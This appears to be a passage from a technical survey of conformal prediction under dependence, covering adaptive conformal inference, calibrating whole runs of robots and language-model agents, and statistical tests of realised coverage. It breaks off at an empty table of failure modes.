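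Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict the volatility of twelve stocks. They refitted a standard volatility model every day to the last 1,250 trading days and measured coverage over windows of 500 days. They show four stocks in detail, which they chose because a fixed level had clearly failed on them. For these four, the adaptive method's coverage varied no more than it would if each interval missed independently with probability 10%. With a fixed level, the intervals failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method also performed well on the other eight stocks.

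### Correct long-run coverage with useless sets

The system in the earlier example, which outputs the whole real line for nine hours and the empty set in the tenth, has perfect long-run coverage. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that long-run coverage alone is too weak a requirement.

Adaptive conformal inference can do nearly the same thing. Suppose the operator never refreshes her calibration scores, and demand changes so much that every new error is larger than all of them. Every finite interval then misses. Each miss lowers the level until it drops below 0, and the method then outputs the whole real line. After nine hits the level is back at 0 or above, and the method outputs a finite interval, which misses again. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so long-run coverage is exactly 90%, but the operator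 never gets a useful interval.

The guarantee also does not restrict the risk at any particular time. With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the interval can miss 23 hours in a row without violating the bound. In *conformalForecast*, Wang and Girolimetto (2026) note that correct long-run coverage does not imply correct coverage for each forecast or in every shorter window. When they calibrated electricity price forecasts for five Australian regions, 15 to 60 minutes ahead, overall coverage was generally close to the nominal level, but coverage over rolling windows varied between methods and horizons. They add that the one-step guarantee does not automatically extend to longer horizons, because each outcome arrives several steps after the forecast.

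Bastani and colleagues propose the stricter requirement that coverage approach its target both overall and among the rounds that used roughly the same threshold. The system that alternates between the whole line and the empty set fails this test, because its coverage is 100% with one threshold and 0% with the other. Their algorithm meets the requirement for adversarial data, and does so simultaneously for any chosen groups of inputs. Among n rounds with the same group and threshold, the coverage error is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

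Without suitable groups, this requirement still doesn't control the next-step risk. The fixed interval for the autoregression has only one threshold, so it meets the requirement even though its next-step risk is far higher after a large error than after a small one. The operator could detect the problem by adding a group for hours that follow a large error, but she has to think of that group herself.

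A different approach is to keep the level close to its best value over short periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds of this kind for a method that adapts to the speed of the shift. Interpreting them as bounds on coverage given the results of earlier predictions requires assuming that this coverage changes smoothly with the level.

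### Adding up the deviations at each step

Liang and colleagues call their sum of absolute coverage deviations the training-conditional regret. If c_t is the probability that the set at time t covers the answer, given all past data, the regret over T steps is

E|c₁ − (1−α)| + … + E|c_T − (1−α)|.

The regret divided by T is an upper bound on the gap between long-run expected coverage and its target. A small gap does not imply small average regret, as the useless sets show.

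DriftOCP takes a score trained on separate data and works in rounds of 3 steps, then 9, then 27, and so on. During each round, it keeps the threshold fixed at the 1−α quantile of the previous round's scores. Longer rounds give more accurate quantiles as long as the distribution stays the same. To detect changes, the algorithm checks every stretch of the current round that ends at the present step. It divides the difference between the actual and expected numbers of hits in each stretch by the square root of the stretch's length. If any result is too large, the algorithm discards the old rounds and starts again with a round of 3 steps.

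Scanning every starting point matters when the distribution drifts back and forth. If coverage is too high for a while and then too low, the errors since the start of the round can cancel, but the drift is still detectable in a stretch that begins when coverage first becomes too low.

If the score distribution changes abruptly at m unknown times, the regret is of order √((m+1)T), up to logarithmic factors. For gradual drift, let V be the sum of the distances between successive score distributions, measured by the largest difference between their cumulative distribution functions. The regret is then of order √T + V^(1/3)T^(2/3). Liang and colleagues prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on these rates in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors. With three changes in a year of hourly data, √((m+1)T) is 187, or an average deviation of 2.1 percentage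 points per hour. With one change every thousand hours, the average would be about 3.3 points.

These figures leave out the constants, which are large. With the detection limits in the theorem, the alarm cannot go off in the first year of hourly data, even if every interval misses. For example, the round that starts at hour 3,280 lasts at most 6,561 hours. If every interval in that round missed, the test statistic would reach 72.9, below its limit of 73.9. A practical version would need much lower limits, so the theorem is more useful for describing how regret grows with T than for predicting how large the regret will be.

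A more serious restriction for the operator is that the observations must be independent, although their distribution may change. Under independence, coverage given the past depends on the past only through the threshold, so a good estimate of the current quantile is enough. In the autoregression, the latest error also affects the next-step risk, so even a correct quantile leaves that risk an average of 13 points away from 10%, and the regret grows in proportion to T. Clusters of misses may also set off the alarm when the distribution has not changed.

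Liang and colleagues extend the algorithm to models that learn from the same stream. The rates are similar if changing one of n training observations moves any prediction by at most a constant divided by n, and if the conditional distribution of the answer is smooth. This version also requires independent data.

### What enforcing long-run coverage costs

If the data are independent with a fixed distribution, the coverage of split conformal prediction sets converges to the target. The coverage of adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size does not converge, because the method changes its level after every outcome. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) shows that coverage does converge if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. But smaller steps weaken the guarantee for arbitrary sequences.

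*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* determines how much of this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a method must keep its miss rate after T steps within cT^(−b) of α on every possible sequence, where a larger b means a stricter requirement. If the data are in fact independent and b is at most 1/2, the smallest achievable sum of the method's coverage deviations is of order √T, the same as for split conformal prediction without the requirement. If b is larger, it is of order T^b.

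The change comes at b = 1/2 because the number of misses varies by chance even with perfect sets. If each set misses independently with probability exactly 10%, the number of misses in 10,000 hours has a standard deviation of 30. With c = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the number may differ from the expected 1,000 by 315, so the requirement hardly ever affects the sets. With b = 0.7, it may differ by only about eight, so the method has to keep replacing good sets with ones that force a hit or a miss, even if it knows the true distribution.

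A simple method achieves the best rate. It runs split conformal prediction and counts the misses so far. If another miss would break the upper limit, it outputs the whole real line, and if another hit would break the lower limit, it outputs the empty set. Otherwise it outputs the conformal set. The guarantee for arbitrary sequences relies entirely on these two uninformative sets, but with independent data and b below 1/2 the method almost never outputs them.

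Adaptive conformal inference is less efficient. In a version that moves the threshold directly, steps proportional to t^(b−1) satisfy the same kind of requirement, but the sum of the deviations grows like T^((1+b)/2). At b = 1/2 and T = 250,000, this is about 22 times √T, ignoring constants. Simulations with 500 independent streams of that length agreed with the predicted rates for b = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the adaptive method accumulated deviations faster in all three cases.

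The result compares independent data with arbitrary sequences, so it does not show how much the requirement worsens performance in a stationary but dependent series. The effect is probably larger than for independent data, because misses cluster. In the chain of bad and ordinary hours, the number of misses of a fixed 90% set in 10,000 hours has a standard deviation of 90, compared with 30 if misses were independent. With c = 0.5 and b = 1/2, the allowed deviation is 50 misses in both cases, so the method would often have to override a set that has the right long-run coverage.

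## Calibrating on many independent trajectories

The operator has one long record, and most of her difficulties come from the dependence between its hours. Other settings produce many separate runs, such as a robot repeating a task, a clinic following many patients, or a language-model agent working through a list of assignments. If the runs are independent, the methods for independent data apply with each whole run treated as one observation, and the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way.

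### One loss per run

Suppose a developer has records of an agent doing 200 tasks, each with 50 steps. At every step, the system outputs a set of possible next actions, which should contain the correct one. A step's score is high if the model gave the correct action a low probability.

If a single wrong action can ruin a task, the loss of a run should be 1 when any of its 50 sets misses the correct action and 0 otherwise. With a common threshold, all 50 sets contain the correct action exactly when the largest of the 50 scores is at or below that threshold. The developer therefore keeps only the largest score from each run and treats the 200 maxima as an ordinary calibration sample. For a 90% target, the threshold is the 181st smallest maximum. A new run then has no misses with probability at least 90%.

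*Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves this in a few lines. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (2024) targets the same kind of coverage. It assumes the trajectories are exchangeable but makes no assumption about dependence over time within each one.

The developer could instead calibrate each step separately across runs and add up the miss probabilities, as *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) does. Each of the 50 steps may then miss with probability only 0.2%, and a finite threshold at that level needs at least 499 runs, compared with nine for calibrating on the maximum score. *PASC* (2026) compared the two approaches on a three-stage language-processing pipeline and found that, with sets of the same size, using the maximum gave coverage 3 percentage points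 higher. But using the maximum requires the scores of all stages on the same calibration data. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, therefore recommends adding up the risks when the stages come from different vendors and only separate certificates are available.

One difficult step can dominate the maximum and make the sets too large at the other steps. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) reduces this problem by giving each step its own weight. It chooses the weights on some of the calibration runs and sets the threshold on the others, because runs used to fit the weights would no longer be comparable to a new run.

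If occasional misses are acceptable, the loss can be the fraction of steps missed. This fraction never increases as the sets grow, so conformal risk control applies. The developer chooses the lowest threshold at which the fractions from the 200 runs average at most 9.55%, and the expected fraction in a new run is then at most 10%. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, get the same threshold by giving every group of observations the same total weight, whatever its size. They also show that, without ties, coverage exceeds its target by at most 2/(n+1) for n calibration groups, which is about 1 percentage point for 200 runs, however many steps each contains.

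The choice of loss makes a large difference. If steps were independent and each set covered with probability 90%, only 0.5% of the 50-step runs would have no misses.

### Two hundred runs are not 10,000 observations

When the runs are independent, the next-run and fresh-draw risks are equal, and the Beta distribution and binomial correction apply to whole runs. If the runs are exchangeable but not independent, only the marginal guarantee is ensured.

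Coverage of a new run has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points across calibration samples. Treating the 10,000 steps as independent would give 0.3 points. The number of independent units can also be smaller than the number of runs. If 20 users supplied ten runs each, and each user's ten runs have the same worst score, there are only 20 independent units.

| What is treated as independent | Units | Standard deviation of coverage | Rank for 90% coverage with 95% confidence |
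|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 0.3 points | 9,050 |
| Runs | 200 | 2.1 points | 188 |
| Users with ten runs each | 20 | 6.3 points | none |

The spread of single-step coverage depends on how similar the steps within a run are. If the miss indicators of any two steps in a run have a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 steps carry as much information as about 1,700 independent ones, and the standard deviation is 0.7 points. If all 50 steps of a run have the same score, the standard deviation is again 2.1 points. The 9,050th smallest step score is then the 181st smallest run score, and a guarantee that should fail for 5% of calibration samples fails for 47%.

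Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts*, measured the effect of counting the wrong unit. Their controller pushes a simulated T-shaped block. It forecasts how the block will move and commits to as many of the next eight commands as it can while keeping the bound on its forecast error within 32 pixels. They replayed recorded demonstrations, using 60 episodes for calibration and 60 for testing.

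With bounds calibrated on 877 time windows pooled from the calibration episodes, the controller committed to 6.9 commands on average, but the error exceeded the tolerance in 29 of the 60 test episodes. Calibrating on the 60 episode maxima instead reduced the average to 4.0 commands and the number of test episodes that exceeded the tolerance to four. Over 12 reshufflings of the data, the pooled bounds held throughout an episode 24% of the time, compared with 90% for the bounds from episode maxima.

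In the main split, the bounds from the maxima held throughout 51 of the 60 test episodes, or 85%. This is compatible with the 90% guarantee, because coverage has a standard deviation of 3.8 points with 60 calibration units, and measuring it on 60 test episodes adds an error of similar size.

### Building the sets as the run unfolds

A deployed system processes one step at a time, but it does not need the largest score of its run in advance because it can apply the threshold for the maximum at every step. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this method for robots directed by a language model. The model proposes several next actions, and the robot keeps those whose scores pass the threshold. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

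In the calibration runs, every step follows correct earlier actions. The same is true of a new run as long as each set contains the correct action and the person picks it. After the first miss, the new run may differ from the calibration runs, but it already counts as a failure.

Ren and colleagues also give a conditional guarantee that holds with 99% confidence, using 400 calibration runs. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 374th smallest maximum, and the sets cover 93.3% of runs on average. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later method for language-model planners, also calibrates on the worst step of each mission.

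### Where the guarantee for runs stops

A guarantee for whole runs averages over everything that can happen in them. Suppose one run in ten begins with a failed tool call, and 80% of these runs later contain a miss, compared with 2.2% of the others. The overall risk is 10%, but it is 80% once the first call has failed. The developer could calibrate separately on the runs that began this way. She has about 20 of them, which is enough for a finite 90% set with a marginal guarantee, but she needs 29 for a conditional guarantee at 95% confidence.

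Late steps have the same problem. If 5% of the remaining runs end at each step, only about 16 of the 200 reach step 50.

Runs may differ in length, as long as future lengths come from the same distribution. If the agent moves from 50-step to 100-step tasks, the maximum is taken over twice as many steps. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, coverage of whole runs would fall from 90% to 81%. Length can also be related to difficulty, for instance when an agent keeps retrying tasks that it cannot solve. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) relaxes the requirement of exchangeable lengths, but it assumes that a group's size gives no information about its distribution. Lee and Matni cite varying lengths and starting conditions as a reason to study single trajectories.

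Changing the controller also changes the distribution of trajectories. When Li and colleagues let a controller act in the simulator instead of replaying demonstrations, 15 of 60 episodes exceeded the tolerance. Recalibrating on separate episodes generated by that controller reduced the number to two, but the controller then had to call its policy almost twice as often.

When runs share users or tasks, the calibration unit should be larger than a single run. If future runs will come from new users, the developer should calibrate on one loss per user. The problem is harder when an agent writes notes for its later runs, because each run then depends on the earlier ones and the runs form a time series. Restoring the same memory before every run removes this dependence.

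### Calibrated steps and calibrated runs

Many agent systems attach a confidence to each step and multiply them to estimate the probability that the run succeeds. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can fail even if each confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that steps given confidence p succeed a fraction p of the time.

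In their example, a single fair coin decides both steps of a run. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is calibrated for each, and the product of the two confidences is 1/4. But the run succeeds with probability 1/2 if both steps succeed on heads, and never succeeds if one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Over 50 steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the probability that all succeed can be anything from 0 to 90%.

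Multiplying the steps' success probabilities gives the exact probability that the whole run succeeds if each one is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. But estimating these conditional probabilities requires runs that succeeded at every earlier step, and such runs become rare at late steps. Lin and colleagues also note that treating successive steps as exchangeable removes the usual justification for conformal coverage, because each step depends on the history.

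In experiments on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, success at a step was positively correlated with success at all earlier steps. The product of the average success rates therefore underestimated how often runs remained free of failures.

Their analysis of the product assumes that no later step can repair a failure, which often isn't true of agents. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested a system that sends difficult steps to a larger model. It got 84% of actions right and completed 69% of tasks, which took 4.1 steps on average. If errors had been independent and irreparable, only about half the tasks would have succeeded. Younesi chose the system's thresholds on validation data and gives no finite-sample guarantee.

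### ToolChain-CRC

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate on complete runs of agents that retrieve documents, call tools and then write an answer. Each step has a risk score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the retrieval confidence, which is available while the agent works. An auditor or automatic check later labels whether the step really failed. The step scores S₁, …, S_T combine into a run score,

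1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T),

which is high if any step looks risky. The labels combine in the same way.

The system accepts a run if its score is at most λ and otherwise intervenes, for example by abstaining or asking a person. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a failed run and 0 otherwise. With 200 calibration runs and the target of α = 8% that Opoku and Banahene use, conformal risk control sets λ to the largest value at which the system accepts at most 15 failed runs. If complete runs are exchangeable, this gives a marginal guarantee that the expected loss of a new run is at most 8%.

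Scoring the whole run matters because an answer can look sound even when the agent retrieved the wrong document. In a test built from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension dataset, Opoku and Banahene made retrieval harder after calibration. A rule calibrated on the final answer alone then accepted failures in 31.7% of runs, while rules calibrated on whole runs accepted almost none.

The results were less favourable in the most realistic test of ToolChain-CRC. An agent retrieved passages, called a counting tool when needed and answered, and the tasks again became harder after calibration. Calibrating on whole runs without correcting for drift gave a risk of 22.9%, nearly three times the target. ToolChain-CRC reduced it to 5.5%, but intervened in 86.4% of runs. Since the loss counts interventions as zero, the 5.5% is a share of all runs. The system accepted only 13.6% of runs, so someone who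 acts on the accepted answers would face a failure rate of about 40%. The test used deterministic tools and no commercial language model, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform in a production system.

To correct for drift, the method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones in their requests, retrieved text and tool calls. For weights wᵢ, the effective sample size is n_eff = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². With m candidate thresholds, the weighted average loss must be at most α − ε, where

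ε = √(ln(m/δ) / (2n_eff)).

With probability at least 1−δ, the risk is then at most α plus a drift term. This term is the distance between the current runs and the weighted calibration runs, times a constant that bounds how quickly risk can change with that distance.

In the realistic test, n_eff averaged 321. With 100 candidate thresholds and δ = 5%, ε would be 10.9 percentage points, which exceeds the 8% target, so the theorem could not certify any threshold. The drift term also has to be estimated. In a separate check, ε and the estimated drift term totaled 67.5 points, while the measured risk was 0.3% and the system intervened in 97.7% of runs. Opoku and Banahene therefore present the drift bound as a warning signal and claim the exact guarantee only for exchangeable runs.

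ToolChain-CRC can also stop a run early, using a martingale alarm that goes off with probability at most δ while the risk is acceptable. The theorem for the alarm does not bound how often it misses a risky run. The alarm also uses losses as they occur, but the audited labels arrive later.

### When calibration changes the agent's behaviour

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, consider an agent whose calibration determines how it acts, and therefore what it observes next. The agent has a safe policy, whose risk is assumed to be at most α, and uses data from it to decide how far to move towards a more ambitious, untested policy. Each candidate policy is made by capping the ratio of the ambitious policy's probabilities to the safe policy's at some value β, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Raising β moves the agent from the safe policy towards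 the ambitious one. If a candidate takes an action three times as often as the safe policy did, each past observation of that action counts three times in the estimate of the candidate's risk. Calibration raises β from its lowest value for as long as the weighted average loss, including a worst-case loss for the next observation, stays at or below α. For losses between 0 and B, the expected loss is then at most α + max(α, B−α)·s, where s is the expected relative change in β when one observation is replaced. In an experiment on designing sequences, more than 80% of the uncontrolled model's proposals soon violated the constraints, while moderate control reduced the violations and slightly improved the best designs. The guarantee is marginal, and it requires that the distribution of inputs is stable and that the agent can compute its policies' probabilities. The exact weights take too long to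 compute, so the experiments use approximations that the guarantee does not cover.

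## Checking a deployed set and stating its guarantee

Suppose the operator's 90% interval contained the actual demand in 85% of the hours in a test window. This 85% is the realised coverage. To decide whether the interval is faulty, she needs to know how much realised coverage varies by chance.

### The standard error of realised coverage

The chance variation has two sources. The calibration period may have been calmer than usual, which makes the threshold too low, or the test window may have been stormier than usual. Zhai and colleagues show that in long windows, realised coverage minus 90% is approximately the share of test scores below the true 90% quantile minus the share of calibration scores below it.

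If the dependence fades quickly enough, the two averages are nearly independent, so their variances add. With n calibration scores and m test scores, realised coverage is then roughly normal around 90%, with standard error

σ√(1/n + 1/m),

where σ² is the long-run variance of the indicators that a score is below the quantile. The result assumes that both windows come from the same stationary series, that the model comes from separate data and that the threshold stays fixed during the test. Because of the 1/n term, even an endless test window cannot reduce the standard error below σ/√n.

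### Estimating σ from blocks

The operator can estimate σ from the calibration period.

1. Divide the period into B consecutive blocks of ℓ hours.
2. In each block, compute the fraction of scores at or below the threshold.
3. Average the squared deviations of these fractions from their mean and multiply by ℓ. The result is the estimate of σ².

This works because an average over ℓ hours has a variance of about σ²/ℓ when ℓ is long compared with the dependence.

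An invented example has 2,000 calibration hours in ten blocks of 200, with coverages of 96, 87, 92, 83, 94, 91, 95, 86, 91 and 85%. Their mean is 90% and their average squared deviation is 18.2 squared percentage points, or 0.00182. Multiplying by the block length of 200 gives σ² = 0.364, so σ is 0.603. This σ² is about four times the value of 0.09 for independent scores.

In a test window of 600 hours, the interval covers 510, or 85%. The standard error is 0.603 × √(1/2,000 + 1/600), or 2.8 percentage points, so coverage is 1.78 standard errors below its target. A one-sided normal test for low coverage rejects at the 5% level if the shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard errors, so the interval fails.

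But ten blocks give only a rough estimate of σ. Zhai and colleagues allow for this by replacing the normal cutoff with √(B/(B−1)) times the corresponding cutoff of Student's t distribution with B−1 degrees of freedom. With ten blocks, the cutoff rises to 1.93, and the interval passes. If the operator had assumed independence, she would have calculated a standard error of 1.4 points and concluded that coverage this low occurs by chance in only about one window in 6,000.

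This test checks whether the calibration procedure works as intended, and the 1/n term allows for an unlucky calibration period. To test whether this particular interval has a fresh-draw coverage of at least 90%, she should drop that term, because an unlucky calibration period would lower the very coverage she is testing. The standard error is then σ/√m, or 2.5 points, and the observed coverage is 2.03 standard errors below its target, just beyond the cutoff. The 600 hours are therefore weak evidence against the interval but are compatible with a sound procedure. *The Exceedance Design Effect* likewise separates the variation in coverage between fitted thresholds from the sampling noise of a finite test set.

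Blocks must be long enough to contain most of the dependence, but longer blocks leave fewer of them to average over. In the earlier chain of bad and ordinary hours, the variance of a sum over ten hours is 5.4 times what it would be under independence. Over 200 hours it is 8.8 times, close to the limit of nine.

The concentration bound of Oliveira and colleagues also applies to a test window and doesn't require a normal approximation, but it gives a much less sensitive test than the standard error does. For the same chain, with a year of calibration data and a year of test data, a test based on the bound with a false-alarm probability of at most 10% flags coverage only below about 76%, compared with 88.3% for the standard error.

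### False alarms in two volatility models

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on the two volatility models mentioned earlier. In the first, the size of each shock depends on the previous value. In the second, volatility follows its own autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9. They generated 10,000 series for each pairing of model and sample size, with calibration and test windows of equal length.

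With about 524,000 observations in each window, a two-sided test that assumed independence and had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% rejected 16% of the time in the first model and 32% in the second. These rates follow from the spreads given earlier, which were 1.40 and 1.97 times the value for independent data. In the second model, the true standard error is nearly twice the assumed one, so a test meant to flag deviations beyond 1.96 standard errors flags those beyond about one true standard error, and 32% of normally distributed deviations are that large.

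More data do not solve this problem, because the assumed spread is wrong by a constant factor. With 512 observations in each window, the false-alarm rates were already 14% and 31%.

Tests based on the block estimate had false-alarm rates of 5.5% and 5.6% in the largest samples. With 512 observations and normal cutoffs, the rates were too high, at 10.5% and 12.9%. The Student correction reduced them to 4.8% and 6.2%, so it matters most when the operator has only a few blocks.

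### Measuring dependence by changing one input

Zhai and colleagues prove these results with the functional dependence measure, which quantifies the earlier idea of changing one of the independent random inputs that drive a series. Suppose the input at hour 0 is replaced with a fresh draw and the others stay the same. Let θ_k be the square root of the largest probability, over all thresholds, that exactly one of the original and altered scores at hour k is below the threshold. Let Θ be the sum of θ_k over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If Θ is finite, the indicators have short memory.

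The earlier coin-toss autoregression never mixes, but the effect of changing one toss on later values halves with each step. Zhai and colleagues use a version rescaled to take values between 0 and 1, with the distance from 1/2 as the score. They show that θ_k is at most min(1, 2^((1−k)/2)), so Θ is at most 4.42.

A finite Θ also gives a bound on marginal coverage. The share of n calibration scores below any fixed threshold has a standard deviation of at most Θ/√n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the calibrated threshold is therefore unlikely to be far from the true quantile. Balancing the size of a possible error in the threshold against its probability shows that marginal coverage differs from 1−α by at most

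2/n + 3(Θ²/(4n))^(1/3),

as long as n is large enough. The bound holds for the hour right after calibration and for every later hour.

For the coin-toss series and a 90% target, the bound applies only with at least about 39,000 scores. At that size it allows an error of 15 percentage points, and with a million scores it still allows 5. When Zhai and colleagues simulated the square of this series 20,000 times, coverage was much closer to the target, at 88.8% with 32 calibration scores and 90.2% with 4,096.

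A second bound shrinks like 1/√n, but it requires the next score to have a bounded density given the past. The coin-toss series fails this condition because its next score can take only two values. For series that mix exponentially fast, Barber and Pananjady's bound of order log n/n is better than either. Zhai and colleagues add results for series to which that bound does not usefully apply.

Because the measure concerns the indicators and not demand itself, the results also cover demand with very persistent swings if the forecast captures them.

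### Very long memory

The standard error σ√(1/n + 1/m) does not apply to series with very long memory, such as the earlier weighted sums of past noise when the weights decline like j^(−b) with b below 0.75. For b = 0.6, Zhai and colleagues simulated calibration and test windows of about a million observations each, and the central 95% of realised coverages ranged from 84.3% to 94.0%. With hourly data, each window would span about 120 years, so 85% coverage over a century would not be enough to show that the interval was faulty.

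Standard corrections for dependence fail here. One common method estimates the long-run variance from the sample autocovariances and uses a normal distribution. At a nominal 5% level, its false alarm rate was 28% with 4,096 observations in each window and 44% with a million. The rate rises with window size because the true spread shrinks more slowly than the method assumes.

Zhai and colleagues instead use block sampling. Within the calibration period, they take many pairs of short adjacent windows, with the two lengths in the same ratio as in the real problem. They calibrate on the first window of each pair and measure coverage on the second. This gives a distribution of coverage errors for short windows, which they rescale to the full length.

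The rescaling factor depends on the strength of the memory, which is estimated by comparing the variance of sums of errors over h hours and over 2h hours. For independent errors, doubling the length doubles the variance, while for b = 0.6 it multiplies the variance by about 3.5. With this method, the false-alarm rate for b = 0.6 was 13.9% with 4,096 observations and 5.7% with a million.

They applied block sampling to hourly electricity demand in New England. They used data from 2023 to correct the published day-ahead forecasts for calendar effects, data from 2024 to calibrate a 90% interval, and data from 2025 to test it. The interval extended 549 megawatts on either side of the corrected forecast and covered 7,987 of the 8,758 hours with recorded demand, or 91.2%.

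| Reference for New England demand | Central 95% range for realised coverage | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent data | 89.1% to 90.9% | about 0.009 |
| Block sampling | 84.4% to 93.5% | 0.56 |

This would be clear evidence that the interval covered too much if the hours were independent, but it is well within the range expected under block sampling. Even 85% would have been inside that range, so for this series a year at 85% would not have shown that the interval was broken.

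The wide range is uncertain. Zhai and colleagues used 7,913 pairs of windows, but these overlap heavily, and the year contains only ten non-overlapping pairs of that length. Each window lasts less than 18 days. The range could be too wide if errors are larger in some seasons than in others. Coverage would then vary more between such short windows than the rescaling allows for, because a full year averages over the seasons. But in the simulations, block sampling rejected too often at similar sample sizes, which suggests that it tends to understate the variation.

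### Why one window cannot confirm a marginal guarantee

A marginal guarantee averages over training sequences, but all the hours in a test window share one training sequence and one threshold. The earlier method produces a perfect set from nine training sequences in ten and a useless one from the tenth, so the coverage measured in a test window will almost always be either 100% or 0%. A longer window only measures the same set's coverage more precisely.

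An evaluator needs many training sequences to estimate the marginal risk. A vendor with 400 independent utilities can count how many intervals miss the next hour's value. An evaluator with a single record can repeat the calibration on separate stretches of it, but must assume that the stretches are nearly independent and come from the same distribution.

Passing a test is also weak evidence when the window is short. In the invented example with 600 test hours and ten blocks, the interval fails the test of the procedure only if its observed coverage is below 84.6%. An interval with true coverage of 85% would therefore pass more than half the time.

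Very long windows cause the opposite problem, where a test fails an interval over a difference no operator would care about. With a million independent hours, the standard error is 0.03 percentage points, so an interval that covers 89.9% instead of 90% fails. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, therefore recommends stating a tolerance in advance and testing, for example, whether coverage is at least 88%. He also recommends one-sided tests, so that a system does not fail for being too cautious.

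Valentin warns that testing many coverage levels at once raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The same problem arises when an operator tests coverage every month. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests and use the result as the threshold for each test.

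### Looking for clustered misses

A prediction set can have a good overall miss rate and still have a high risk of missing at the next step. In a typical window of 1,000 hours, the fixed interval for the earlier autoregression might miss exactly 100 times. It would then pass any test of the overall rate, even though its risk right after a miss is 64%.

If the next-step risk were 10% after every possible past, the misses would be independent, no matter how dependent the demand data were. About 10 of the 100 misses would then come right after another miss, with a standard deviation of about 3. In the autoregression, about 64 of the 100 misses come right after another miss.

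Whether the evaluator can use a test that assumes independence also depends on which guarantee she is checking. She can use the binomial distribution to test the claim that the next-step risk is always 10%, because that claim implies that misses are independent. In the invented example, the interval missed 90 of 600 hours. If the claim were true, the expected number of misses would be 60, with a standard deviation of 7.3. The observed count is about four standard deviations higher, so the test clearly rejects the claim, although the same window gave only weak evidence against the fresh-draw guarantee.

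Valentin writes that temporal dependence is typically weak enough for his tests to remain valid. This is reasonable for forecasts that already use all past information, but wrong for a fixed interval that has correct long-run coverage and clustered misses. Such tests will reject that interval too often.

Wang and Girolimetto note that even the best possible forecasts made h hours ahead can have dependent errors when the errors are fewer than h hours apart, because some of the same unexpected events affect both. If the operator forecasts 24 hours ahead, she should therefore look for clustering among misses at least 24 hours apart, for example by testing the same hour each day.

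Banks have long run such checks, known as backtests, on value at risk, a loss level that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability. A loss beyond that level corresponds to a miss. *Testing Marginal and Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction for Non-Stationary Time Series* (Retzlaff, Schlembach and colleagues, 2025) formally establishes this equivalence and applies backtests to conformal intervals for simulated, electricity and financial series. The tests revealed problems that average coverage and interval width had not. Two of the tests, the Dynamic Binary Test and Geometric Conformal Backtesting, detected dependence and miscalibration caused by drift or by the covariates.

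Risk can vary across inputs as well as over time. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to predict which cases the sets will cover. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better on new data than always predicting a 90% chance of coverage. If one does, coverage is not 90% everywhere, and the classifier helps locate the inputs where it is poor. But a classifier can miss a real pattern. In the earlier example with a huge number of narrow cells, no classifier could learn which cells had poor coverage.

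The operator may also want to check for failures every hour instead of waiting for the end of a window. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025) develop backtests for risk forecasts from e-values, which are measures of evidence that allow continuous monitoring. A simple version tracks a number that starts at 1, doubles after each miss and is multiplied by 8/9 after each hit. If the next-step risk is never above 10%, the expected value of this number never increases, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the miss rate rises to 20%, with independent misses, the number typically takes about three days to reach 20.

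This monitor also tests the next-step claim. Five misses in a row take its value from 1 to 32, so it can raise an alarm even when the interval's long-run risk is exactly 10%. If an operator has promised only a bound on the fresh-draw risk, that alarm does not prove that she has broken her promise.

### Drift, leakage and other failures

Drift can reduce coverage gradually. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation grows by 20% over a year. A fixed interval that starts at 90% coverage ends the year at 83% and averages 86.5% over the year. Plotting coverage over successive windows shows the decline, but the operator must allow for chance variation between windows.

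Coverage may also depend on conditions that change over time, so *Conformal Risk Control for Nonstationary Portfolio VaR* (2026) proposes measuring calibration separately within market regimes. It recommends weighting recent data more heavily by default. If past data are also weighted by how closely their regime resembles the present one, coverage within regimes can become more stable, but forecasts become somewhat more cautious.

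Leakage between training and calibration data has a different effect. If the model has already seen the calibration answers, its errors on them are too small. If those errors are 20% smaller than its errors on new data, a nominal 90% interval covers only 81% from the first day. A sudden change in demand can look the same. To distinguish the two, the operator can measure the errors on old data that she used for neither training nor calibration. If these are also larger than the calibration errors, leakage is the more likely cause.

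| Failure | Typical signs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
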